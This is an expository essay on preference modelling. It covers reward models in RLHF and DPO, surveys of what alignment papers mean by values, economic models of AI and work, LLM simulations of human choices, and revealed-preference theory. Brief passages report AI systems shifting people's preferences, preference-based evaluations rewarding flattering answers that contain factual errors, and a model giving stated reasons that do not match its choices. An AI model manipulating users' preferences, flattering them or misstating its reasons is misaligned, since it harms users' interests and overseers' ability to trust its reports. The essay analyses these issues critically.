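The 100 annotators in the example were unrealistically decisive. In a noisy-choice model, someone who only mildly prefers A should sometimes pick B. If one person judged the same pair hundreds of times, how often they picked A would show how strongly they preferred it. A 60 per cent share for A would imply a score gap of 0.4, and a 99 per cent share a gap of 4.6. In real datasets, each pair usually has a single judgement, and developers pool the judgements of many people. A 55 per cent share for A could then mean that everyone slightly prefers A, or that 55 per cent of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.

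Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much reward users can lose through this confusion. They assume that each user has their own rewards, between 0 and 1, and chooses noisily according to them. The usual procedure fits a single set of rewards to everyone's choices, and so describes what they call a "mythical" user. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best average reward that any policy could give the real users to the average that the method achieves. If $\beta$ is 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one more than 99 per cent of the time. Even then, no method that gets one comparison from each user can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5, so users may get only 40 per cent of the best possible average reward.

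RLHF and DPO do worse. Their worst case is at least about twice as bad for large $\beta$, and it can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when the policy has to stay near the starting model. A rival method roughly attains the best possible guarantee by looking for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in head-to-head votes. These bounds cover every conceivable population, so they do not measure how badly an actual chatbot serves its users. They do show that the loss of intensity comes partly from the limits of the data and partly from the standard method, since another method has a better guarantee using the same comparisons.

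One response is to collect different data, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) did in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They set aside disagreement between people and consider a single developer who must decide which improvements matter most. One candidate model corrects a dangerous medical error, while another improves the style of two other answers. Comparisons give the first model one win and the second model two. Two developers could agree about which answer is better in all three cases and still want different models, because they weigh the cases differently. Their comparisons would be identical, so any algorithm that uses only comparisons must give both developers the same model, and one of them won't get the model they want.

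The Bradley-Terry model does not solve this problem, because it estimates how much a difference matters from how often people prefer one answer to the other. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone will prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The model would therefore assign a similarly large gap in scores to both pairs.

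Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. The annotators reported that this took them only 6 to 10 per cent longer. The researchers then adapted DPO to match the sums. In one test, annotators chose between pairs of simple models that differed on three requests. The adapted method favoured the model they liked better in 90 per cent of 401 cases, against 83 per cent for ordinary DPO. After full-scale training, the two methods favoured the preferred answer in new pairs about equally often, at 51.6 and 51.1 per cent. The adapted method did better where the annotators had named large sums, and worse on matters of style.

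This is good evidence that people can report intensity and that the reports are useful. But the sums were hypothetical, and how much someone offers depends on how much money they have as well as how much they care. The researchers suggest dividing each annotator's figures by how much those figures vary, which stops people who offer large sums from dominating. It would also erase the difference between someone who cares a lot about everything and someone who cares little about anything.

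### Outcomes or decisions

So far the hidden reward has been a property of the answer, but annotators might instead be judging how good a decision it was to give that answer. Knox and colleagues tested this with short clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves cost 1 or 2. The experimenters taught people these amounts and then asked which of two clips they preferred.

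Most research assumes that people compare what the van earned during each clip, its *partial return*. Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare *regret*, which is how far the van's moves fell short of the best available. For example, the van might take two steps towards its destination in one clip and two steps away from it in another. Each clip costs 2 dollars, so someone judging by partial return would be indifferent, but someone judging by regret would prefer the first.

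In 1,812 preferences from 50 people, regret predicted choices better than partial return did. The average loss, calculated as it is for reward models, was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for tossing a coin. Both theories still left a great deal unexplained, since a loss of 0.57 amounts to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 57 per cent. The experiment also covered only one small game, and the experimenters supplied the values.

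If people do judge by regret, researchers have for years misinterpreted the scores their reward models produce. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that these scores would then estimate how much worse each action is than the best one available. A system that maximises them still behaves optimally if they are exact, which may explain why the usual assumption works so well in practice. When the scores contain errors, the system can acquire an arbitrary tendency to end a task early or to avoid ending it.

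When a chatbot gives a single answer, the two theories lead to the same training code and differ only in what the score means. In a longer conversation, that difference could matter. A tutor who gives away the solution provides more in that turn than one who gives a hint, but the hint may leave the student better prepared for the next problem.

The wording of the question affects which standard people apply. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same delivery game and kept the value of everything fixed. They shifted people's choices towards partial return or regret by displaying the relevant figure, training people to work it out, and in some cases just rephrasing the question. They also cite experiments in which annotators overrode their own judgement because they believed their answers would shape an AI system.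 They conclude that annotators' judgements resemble survey measurements more than observations of stable preferences. To interpret a score, a developer would then need to know what the annotators thought they were being asked.

### What alignment papers mean by values

Researchers often describe all this as aligning AI with human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined what researchers mean by the phrase. The team started from four highly cited papers, found 576 others from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept 94 in which values were a central concern. Two team members read each paper and coded it by answering a fixed set of questions. The table gives some of the results and how often coders agreed.

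| Question | Result | Coders agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define or describe values? | 79% do not | 75.1% |
| Does it treat values as measurable? | 90% do | 88.8% |
| Does it base values on preferences or on principles? | 82% preferences, 9% principles | 85.5% |
| Does it use utility maximisation? | 87% do | 84.2% |
| Is its description of values thin or thick? | 66% thin, 3% thick | 52.8% |

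The review also found that 91 per cent of the papers did not identify whose values they referred to. Smart and colleagues conclude that the field has adopted a theory of value from economics, mostly without discussing it. *Preferentism*, the view that preferences adequately represent what people value, has become a working assumption.

This result is partly due to the choice of starting papers, which include the 2017 paper that popularised learning from human comparisons and two influential reports on training language models with human feedback. Papers that cite them are likely to use the same technique, and, as Smart and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who trains a policy against a reward model is maximising utility in the relevant sense. The 87 per cent figure therefore describes this line of research fairly but is a poor estimate for everyone who works on AI and values. The sample also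 ends in 2024, so it misses later work, including recent written specifications of how models should behave.

The figures on thick and thin descriptions are the weakest. Coders agreed on only about half the papers, which suggests that they had not settled what counted as thick. The other agreement rates look high partly because most papers fell into one category, so coders would often agree by chance. On a measure that corrects for this, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, no question in the review scored above 0.54. Still, the finding that most papers leave values undefined is plausible, and readers can check it against the papers.

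### AI judges in place of annotators

Smart and colleagues also report that AI judges are replacing human annotators, a trend they call "alignment without humans". Some papers in their sample describe people as unreliable, expensive or slow, and instead use a language model to compare the answers or to simulate the people whose preferences the researchers want. The review cites enough examples to establish that the practice exists, but it is less informative about how common the practice has become, because its coders agreed only 58 per cent of the time about where a paper got its values from.

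Even research in favour of richer human data relies on AI judges. Whitfill and Slocum used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to classify their comparisons as important or only about style. In their simulated experiment, they took the "true" preferences from an existing reward model.

An AI judge may apply criteria written by its developers, so people still contribute, though fewer of them. It may instead imitate earlier annotators, which carries the faults of pooled comparisons into the new data. A judge trained on the choices of the hundred annotators in the condolence example would tend to choose the note about a better place, and it could do so a million times without another person considering the matter. Smart and colleagues worry that using AI judges closes off ways for people to contest the values in a system. Human annotators, for example, can complain to whoever hired them if they object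 to a pair of answers.

### Reading a score as a preference

Annotators' picks are better evidence of considered judgement than clicks are, because annotators stop to compare two answers. But training uses the picks only as responses to predict. The Bradley-Terry model would also fit the behaviour of Skinner's pigeon, which pecked one key three times as often as the other. The gap between the two keys' scores would be $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Unlike the pigeon, annotators could explain their choices, but the standard loss doesn't use explanations. Offers of money also show how strongly someone feels, but not why.

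The theory behind the formula is mentalist in form. Rafailov and colleagues write of a hidden reward that generates people's choices, which a mentalist could take to be a real state of each annotator's mind. The fitted score is harder to interpret that way. It comes from many people, some of whom were following instructions about what to count as helpful or harmless, so it need not match what any of them prefers. In a passage quoted by Smart and colleagues, the developers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that they had aligned their model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense.

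Developers often evaluate the finished chatbot by counting how often people or AI judges prefer its answers to another model's. This test can share the faults of the training data. Whitfill and Slocum cite studies in which preference-based measures favoured longer, more polished or more flattering answers, sometimes even when they contained factual errors. Similar annotators making new comparisons could easily miss those errors, which fact-checking would find.

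## How economists of AI represent people, and how AI now simulates them

Economists who forecast the effects of AI have to describe millions of people with a few equations. In most of their models, a person is a worker who earns a wage and a consumer who gets utility from what the wage buys. Other researchers use language models to simulate people in detail, often to try out a survey or an experiment before paying anyone to take part.

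### Workers and consumers in models of AI

A *task-based model* treats production as a list of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) uses such a model to estimate how much AI will add to output. Workers have three properties in the model: their number, their hourly output on each task, and their wages. By Hulten's theorem, the gain in productivity is roughly the share of tasks that AI affects, measured by value, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affects 5 per cent of tasks and makes them 14 per cent cheaper, the gain is 0.7 per cent. Acemoglu estimated a gain slightly below that over ten years. The estimate is dated because it used evidence from early chatbots, but anyone can put newer numbers into the same formula.

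*Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (2024) lists Acemoglu's model among many that assume constant employment, or *inelastic labour supply*. People in these models work the same amount whatever happens to their pay or the job itself, so a teacher who would hate to hand over her marking to a machine is identical to one who would be delighted. Acemoglu does look beyond output in one respect, by discussing how to account for new tasks created by AI that may do more harm than good, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. But this concerns the work's effects on other people, and the model still leaves out workers' own reasons for valuing their jobs.

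Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, took automation to its limit. He assumed that computers will eventually be able to do all economically valuable work, and that computing power will keep growing. The amount of work of type $\omega$ that gets done is

$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)},$$

where $L$ is human labour, $Q$ is computing power, and $\alpha$ is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour. The table lists the terms in the model that describe people, with something each might have included.

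| Term | What it records | What it could also have included |
|---|---|---|
| $H(s)$ | How many people have skill $s$ | How much they want to work |
| $\Omega(s)$ | The kinds of work they can do | Which kinds they find worthwhile |
| $L(\omega)$ | Human labour used in work $\omega$ | The value of taking part in a shared effort |
| $W(s)$ | The wage for skill $s$ | The status that comes with the job |
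| $\rho$ and $\gamma$ | Impatience, and dislike of uneven consumption over time | The value of being needed |

Nothing in the last column appears in Restrepo's equations. Even utility appears only once, when he works out how to divide computing power between science and production.

Suppose an hour of therapy would take 40 units of computing power to replicate, and each unit could otherwise produce 2 dollars' worth of output. Once AI also provides therapy, a therapist earns 80 dollars an hour, the value of the computing her work saves. Restrepo argues that although patients may want a human being, enough extra computing could make up for the missing "human touch", for example by making the AI therapist available at any hour. If that raised the requirement to 60 units, her wage would be 120 dollars. The model can therefore account for the patient's preference for a person through a higher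 wage, but it has no term for the therapist's satisfaction in helping.

In Restrepo's model, output grows with computing power while wages approach a ceiling, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. But he proves that total wages still end up at least as high as before AI if labour and computing are the only scarce resources. He imagines moving a small cross-section of workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce what they used to. A competitive economy already allocates work to maximise output, so these workers must earn at least as much outside the zone as they would produce inside it.

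The zone would preserve their pay, but nobody outside would depend on what they did there. Restrepo raises this point in his closing discussion, writing that work gave people "the sense that they would be missed". He leaves this out of the model, though it would be easy to add. If utility were $\ln c + m$, with $c$ for consumption and $m$ for the value of being needed, doubling someone's consumption would add $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Anyone who lost an $m$ larger than that would be worse off even with twice the income, though it would be difficult to find out how large $m$ is.

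### Why economists leave so much out

Economists simplify their models of people on purpose. To estimate how much AI will raise output, Acemoglu does not need to know why anyone likes their job, and adding terms that nobody can measure would make his estimate harder to check. Economists also traditionally leave the study of people's ends to other disciplines. In 1932 Lionel Robbins defined economics as the study of how people use scarce means to pursue given ends.

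Some economists study what these models omit. Labour economists estimate the non-wage value of work from differences in pay. If nurses accept £3 an hour less at a hospice than at a private clinic with similar hours and conditions, the difference roughly measures how much they value whatever they prefer about the hospice. Others, such as Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier, model how preferences form when parents try to pass on their own tastes and beliefs. Economists rarely use these methods in models of AI and growth.

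This is a good defence of Acemoglu's productivity estimate, but a weaker one of Restrepo's statement that advanced AI "cannot make us collectively worse off", because his proof covers only income.

### If AI can change what people want

Both models also take people's preferences as given. Some AI researchers object that this assumption will fail once AI systems are far more capable than people. They compare our position to that of a five-year-old with her parents. The child has preferences, but her parents can change many of them, sometimes by pressure or trickery and often just by explaining consequences or letting her try something new. If they are religious, she probably will be too. Adults may find their own preferences just as easy for AI to change, and the new ones may not serve their interests. (There is already some evidence that AI systems shift people's preferences.)

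Economists usually judge an outcome by how far people get what they want. That standard is much weaker when the seller can also decide what the customer wants. Societies protect children from some kinds of influence for this reason, and the critics suggest that adults may come to need similar protection. Economists could then no longer assume that people are the best judges of their own interests.

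Most of Restrepo's results concern production and do not refer directly to preferences. But they rely on a distinction between *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and *supplementary* work, such as live performance, which people value but growth does not require. Only supplementary work can remain exclusively human, and Restrepo acknowledges that the boundary will depend on future preferences. If AI-generated entertainment gradually made people lose interest in concerts, musicians would lose work that could otherwise have remained human, and in the model this would count as consumers getting what they wanted.

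One reply comes from George Stigler and Gary Becker, who argued in 1977 that economists should explain apparent changes of taste by changes in prices, knowledge or skill. On this view, someone who comes to love opera has the same basic wants as before but has learned how to enjoy it. This lets economists keep their mathematics, but it does not distinguish being educated from being conned. Bisin and Verdier's approach is more promising because it allows one party to shape another's tastes deliberately. An economist could replace the parent in their model with a company's AI system.

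The critics go further and argue that most economic models of advanced AI are useless for forecasting because they rest on many doubtful assumptions. If a forecast needs ten assumptions and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6 per cent. This calculation assumes that the ten are independent and that a single error ruins the result. But it matters which assumptions a conclusion depends on, since Acemoglu's estimate, for example, would hold despite most changes in what people want.

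### Simulated economic agents

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) propose a different kind of model person, which they call *Homo silicus* after *Homo economicus*, the rational person of economic theory. A researcher gives a language model a description of a person and a situation, then records what the model chooses. Horton et al. expect this to work because developers train language models on huge amounts of text in which people shop, bargain and complain, and on much of published social science.

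In one of their tests, a player chooses how to divide money with a stranger. She can leave both players with 400, or keep 375 and give the stranger 750. In the original experiment, 52 per cent of people chose the equal split. When language models were given no description of a person to imitate, their choices across six such games were quite different from people's. Llama 3 tended to make selfish choices, while GPT-4o and two other models usually chose the option with the largest total payout.

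Horton and colleagues then created three types of agent, each with a one-line instruction. One type was told "You only care about your own payoff", and the other two cared only about fairness or only about the total payoff. Each instruction is in effect a utility function in words. The researchers looked for the mixture of types whose choices came closest to people's across all six games. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 53 per cent selfish, 37 per cent concerned with the total and 10 per cent concerned with fairness. The selfish and fair types both choose the equal split in the game above, so this mixture predicts that 63 per cent of people will choose it, 11 percentage points more than did.

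The researchers tested the mixture on a set of two-stage games they had not used to choose it. The mean squared error fell from 0.182 to 0.094, a clear improvement, but the predicted share of people making each choice was still typically wrong by about 31 percentage points.

In defence of such an imperfect model, Horton and colleagues cite Milton Friedman's argument that a theory's assumptions do not have to be realistic if its results are useful. They recommend simulations mainly for exploring ideas, which researchers should then test on people. They also decline to conclude that people really are mixtures of three types, since nobody yet knows why a given instruction improves the predictions. (All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, the company whose software they used.)

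Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, but language models learn from what people say. Horton and colleagues respond that the training text also includes records of purchases and people's explanations of how they made decisions. Their response is reasonable, although people choose which decisions to write about.

### A model trained on ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained a version of Llama 3.1 directly on people's choices in psychology experiments. They rewrote 160 experiments as text, including the instructions and everything each participant did, for a total of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained the model to predict the participants' responses, ignoring its errors on the rest of the text.

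They tested the resulting model, Centaur, on the 10 per cent of participants they had left out. The score is an average loss of the kind developers use to train reward models, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64 per cent for the answers people actually gave. The original Llama scored 0.58 (56 per cent), and a set of specialised psychological models scored 0.56 (57 per cent). Centaur also beat the specialised models when the researchers changed an experiment's story from spaceships to magic carpets. In logical reasoning, which they had left out of the training data, the typical probability was only 19 per cent for Centaur, compared with 15 per cent for Llama.

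Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes the inference behind this, which is that a model that behaves like people also shares the mechanisms of human thought. The inference is weak on its own, because two systems can make the same choices in different ways. As further evidence, Binz and colleagues report that Centaur's internal states predicted brain scans of people playing one of the games better than Llama's did, but the improvement was tiny in a study of people reading sentences.

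The researchers also show how a model of behaviour can help in the search for an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model generated the explanation that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fit the data better than the original study's theories, but worse than Centaur. To find where the rule failed, the researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted, and found that people sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. They then worked out a new rule themselves, a weighted blend of the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability, which did as well as Centaur.

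Centaur represents people in general better than it represents individuals. Its training data contain little information about participants' age, personality or income, and most participants come from rich Western countries.

### Agents built from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate specific people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their childhood, family, work and opinions. In the current version of the study, the researchers give each transcript to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and instruct it to answer as that person would. They then compare its answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, with the person's own. Participants took the survey again two weeks later, which shows how consistent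 their own answers are.

| Source of the prediction | Matches the person's answer | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column gives context for Park and colleagues' widely quoted earlier finding that interview-based agents were 85 per cent accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the agents matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as people matched their own when asked again, not that they got 85 per cent of answers right. On that scale, predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75 per cent.

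The interviews still add information about individuals. The researchers estimate that participants directly answer about one in ten of the survey questions in their interviews, and that another four in ten answers can be inferred from what they say. For example, someone who says she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The agents did much worse when money was at stake. In five economic games with real payments, agents given interviews and survey answers had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents given only demographic facts had an error of 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues attribute the agents' errors to their tendency to play more rationally than people do. They also suggest that interviews capture the values people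 express but not how people act on them when they have something to gain.

Other simulations are meant to match whole populations. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) uses no interviews and compares simulated answers with national survey results. On opinion surveys, about 6 per cent of its simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution. Two recent Claude models, given a few examples, did about as well.

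### A simple game that models got wrong

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, tested language models on a little-known game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets an extra 20. Asking for 20 is safe, but a player who expects the other to do so should ask for 19 and collect 39. One who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. People typically ask for 17, which suggests three steps of reasoning.

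The researchers ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models in early 2024. Most models chose 19 or 20 almost every time. GPT-3.5's answers varied more widely than people's do. Giving the models demographic descriptions did not help, and changing the language of the instructions altered the results. Centaur did not match people either. The only model that did was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on the choices and reasons from the original human experiment, so its training data included the results it reproduced.

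Memorization may explain why models had looked more human in other studies. Most of the eight could recite the rules of a famous game that tests the same kind of reasoning, but almost none could recite the rules of this one. All eight are now obsolete, so these results do not show how current models would play. But Park and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 was excessively rational, which suggests that newer models still have trouble playing games as people do.

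Gao and colleagues also asked the models to explain their choices. GPT-4 cited a dislike of losses as its reason for choosing 19, but it also chose 19 in a version of the game that fixed the size of the loss. A model's stated reason can therefore be a poor guide to what it will do, even when its answer is the one a person would give.

### Right answers and right reasons

The growth models and the simulations differ most in the evidence they use. Acemoglu needs figures on tasks and costs, and Restrepo's argument is mostly theoretical, so neither has to ask workers about their jobs. Park and colleagues collected hours of interviews about people's lives, but judged the value of the interviews by how much they improved predictions. Removing 80 per cent of each interview only reduced accuracy in predicting survey answers from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

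It is less clear what a preference is in these models. Restrepo's $\gamma$ is a fixed number that he uses to calculate the best use of computing power, and it implies nothing about what goes on in anyone's mind. Horton and colleagues use an instruction to care only about fairness as a way to predict choices, though it sounds like a description of a motive. Binz and colleagues come closest to mentalism, since they hope to learn how people think.

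Researchers judge the simulations almost entirely by how well they match what people answered or chose. Suppose a woman tells a survey that the government spends too little on childcare, because she once had to give up a job to look after her son. An agent might give the same answer because it has inferred how she votes, and it would be scored as correct. If the government then offered a scheme that excluded single mothers, her reason and the agent's could lead to opposite answers. A researcher could discover this by asking more questions, but would need to know which ones to ask.

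The standard of comparison is also behavioural. If the same woman thinks about her marriage during the two weeks after her interview and changes her mind about divorce, her new answer counts as inconsistent, just as it would if she had ticked the wrong box.

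## The case for relying on choices

Some people who build choice-based models would not mind that a simulated woman gives the right answer about childcare for the wrong reason. Decision theorists, who study choice mathematically, can examine whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing why she made them. Many economists and some philosophers regard this as a strength, and they have several independent arguments for their view.

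### From choices to utilities

Ana's choices from canteen menus gave only a ranking of the dishes. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that choices between gambles contain more information. Suppose the canteen hands out tickets with known chances of different lunches, such as 30 per cent for soup and 70 per cent for pie. The modern textbook version of the theorem assumes that Ana's preferences between tickets satisfy four axioms.

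| Axiom | What it requires of Ana |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two tickets, she prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C |
| Continuity | If she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B |
| Independence | If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise |

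Beck illustrates independence with a coin toss. If heads wins a drink and tails wins nothing, someone who prefers coffee to tea should also prefer a toss for coffee to a toss for tea.

We can now measure Ana's utilities. Give soup, her favourite, the number 1, and pie, her least favourite, the number 0. By continuity, there is some gamble between soup and pie that she likes exactly as much as a certain salad. If that gamble has a 60 per cent chance of soup, salad gets the number 0.6. Next, offer her a ticket with equal chances of salad and pie. Independence lets us replace the salad with the gamble she likes just as much, so the ticket is worth the same to her as a 30 per cent chance of soup, with pie otherwise. Any ticket can be reduced in this way to a chance of soup, and Ana prefers the ticket with the greatest chance. That chance is always equal to the ticket's *expected utility*, the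 average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i), \qquad \text{here } 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.3.$$

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy their axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. That person's utilities are fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

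Most decisions come without stated probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that derives probabilities from preferences as well. He replaced tickets with *acts*, which have a particular outcome in each possible state of the world. Cycling to work, for example, brings a pleasant ride if the day is dry and a soaking if it rains. Savage also required the ranking of acts to be complete and transitive. He recast independence as the *sure-thing principle*: if two acts have the same outcome when it rains, Ana's preference between them must depend only on what happens when it is dry.

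Savage's other main axioms make it possible to separate beliefs from tastes. Ana's preference between two outcomes must be the same in every state, and the event she would rather bet on must not depend on the prize. She must prefer some outcome to another. Finally, it must be possible to divide the states so finely that changing what happens in any one small part would not reverse a definite preference. (There is also a technical axiom for acts with infinitely many outcomes.)

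If Ana would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on a coin landing heads, with a free lunch as the prize either way, she treats rain as more than 50 per cent likely. If she would rather bet on at least one head in two tosses than on rain, she treats rain as less than 75 per cent likely. Comparisons with longer runs of tosses narrow the range further. Savage proved that someone who satisfies all his axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities.

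### What the theorems do and do not prove

Neither theorem requires people to be selfish. The outcomes could be lunches, a daughter's exam results, a promise kept or the survival of a forest. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's rule that a description of the options must include "everything that matters to the agent". A man who visits his aunt out of duty, and would rather be at home, can satisfy every axiom. Decision theorists can also accommodate the dinner guest who avoids the largest apple, by counting "taking the biggest apple on the plate" as a separate outcome, though redescribing outcomes without limit would make any behaviour consistent with the axioms.

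This answers a common complaint about utility theory, but it does not defend every model with a utility function. The theorems did not require Restrepo to leave out the value of being needed. But the axioms do exclude some attitudes. For example, someone who would refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk of betraying a friend, whatever the reward, violates the continuity axiom.

The theorems also do not prove that people satisfy the axioms. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), the philosopher Johanna Thoma accepts that people sometimes violate them, and cites research suggesting that other animals do so in similar circumstances. Defenders often reply that the axioms describe how a rational person would choose. If Ana preferred soup to salad, salad to pie and pie to soup, a trader could keep charging her a penny to swap one dish for another she preferred until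 her money ran out. This is a good argument for transitivity but a weaker one for completeness, because someone who cannot rank two careers might decline to trade.

People who satisfy the axioms choose only "as if" they were maximising expected utility. They need not calculate anything, and their utilities need not measure how much they enjoy things. Ana's 0.6 for salad might mean that she likes it nearly as much as soup, or that she hates gambling over lunch. Dietrich and List point out that most economists consider it meaningless to say that one utility is twice another. If Ben's utility for salad is 0.3, that doesn't show that Ana would enjoy it more than he would.

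Savage's probabilities have a similar weakness. If Ana values a free lunch more on wet days, when she cannot walk to the market, her bet on rain may reflect that preference rather than her forecast.

These limits matter most when someone uses the theory to give advice. If utility meant strength of liking, a cautious person could reasonably turn down the gamble with the highest average liking, and the theorem would not show that she was wrong. It supports maximising expected utility only when the utilities are numbers constructed from her preferences. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2016) therefore argues that mentalism is better for describing how people choose, but that anyone using the theory to say how they should choose needs the behaviourist reading.

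### Choices as the best evidence

In *The case for mindless economics* (2008), Gul and Pesendorfer defend their rule that economists should test theories only against choices. According to Dietrich and List, Gul and Pesendorfer also hold that two theories are the same if they predict the same choices, and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something.

Gul and Pesendorfer start from the data economists have, which are mostly records of people's choices. Their example is risk aversion, the tendency to prefer a safe option to a gamble with a somewhat better average result. No medical examination can measure it. In a passage quoted by the blog Noahpinion (2015), they write that "it can only be revealed through choice behavior". An economist can estimate it from how much people pay for insurance, then test the estimate on other people's insurance. As Noahpinion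 explains, Gul and Pesendorfer don't mind economists taking ideas for models from psychology, but they object to using its findings to confirm or reject those models.

One advantage of choices as evidence is that they are public, so researchers can check one another's records, which Watson could not do with introspection. Another is that the chooser usually has to give something up. A man can say he would pay extra for ethically farmed eggs without losing anything, but if he buys them he has less to spend on everything else. The simulations of Park and colleagues support this, since interviews were little help once real money was at stake.

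However, these advantages only justify giving choices more weight than words, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer want to exclude everything except choices. Dietrich and List reply that no science fixes in advance what counts as evidence. Biologists, for example, adopted the microscope even though their predecessors had worked without it. As early as 1955, the economist John Harsanyi listed both people's choices and their expressions of satisfaction as signs of how much they value a situation.

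A theory's evidence is also different from its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived. Dietrich and List accept that economists might limit themselves to choices to divide the work with psychologists. They find this rule arbitrary but coherent, and it would not make preferences the same as choices.

People have some preferences about outcomes they cannot directly choose. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Marty, who wanted Hillary Clinton to win the presidency in 2008 and hopes that no hurricane hits Puerto Rico. He could have voted for Clinton, but he could not choose the winner, and he cannot affect the weather. His vote is evidence of what he wanted only if we also know what he believed about the candidates. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues more generally that ordinary economic theory has content that no choice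 procedure can reveal, and that economists already use other evidence to fill the gap.

### Wasabi mistaken for avocado

The *argument from belief* is a more basic objection. Beck describes Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado. An observer who concluded that Sam prefers wasabi would make bad predictions about her next meal. If someone told Sam what was on the spoon, her choice could change while her preferences stayed the same. Critics conclude that preferences cannot just be choices.

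People's mistakes can even reveal their tastes, if the observer knows about the mistakes. In an example from *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, a man sees a coin land heads six times in a row. He asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, he asks for the reverse. If he wrongly believes that a long run is likely to end, he is trying to improve his chances of getting blueberries, so he must like them more. If we assume instead that he enjoys betting on a change, we can't infer from his choices which berry he prefers.

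In *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), Thoma answers the argument from belief by accepting a "limited mentalism", on which economists must describe the options as the chooser sees them. Sam thought she was choosing a spoonful of avocado, so an economist should record a preference for avocado. "Preference" can still mean choice, because only the description of the options refers to Sam's mind.

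According to Beck, Thoma requires these descriptions to agree with the person's beliefs and to include any feature the person notices that would change their choice. Beck thinks the obvious reason a feature would change the choice is that the person cares about it, so Thoma has brought motives back under another name.

Thoma can resist part of this argument. An experimenter could discover that the label on a jar matters to Sam by changing the label and watching what she does, without any theory of why it matters. But the experimenter would still need to know that Sam had read the label and believed it, and a log of behaviour does not contain that information. When someone clicks on a video with a misleading title, the recommender records an interest in the actual video, although the viewer chose the one the title described, which was not on offer.

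### Coffee, tea and the advantages of not looking inside

Thoma's main reason for leaving out mental processes is generality. People choose by habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation, or after weeks of thought, and psychologists disagree about how these processes work. Decision theory has also proved useful for studying rats and pigeons. A theory of consistent choice applies to all these cases as long as it treats whatever produces the choices as a closed box, which Thoma and others call *black-boxing*. This also lets economists work without waiting for psychologists to settle their disputes.

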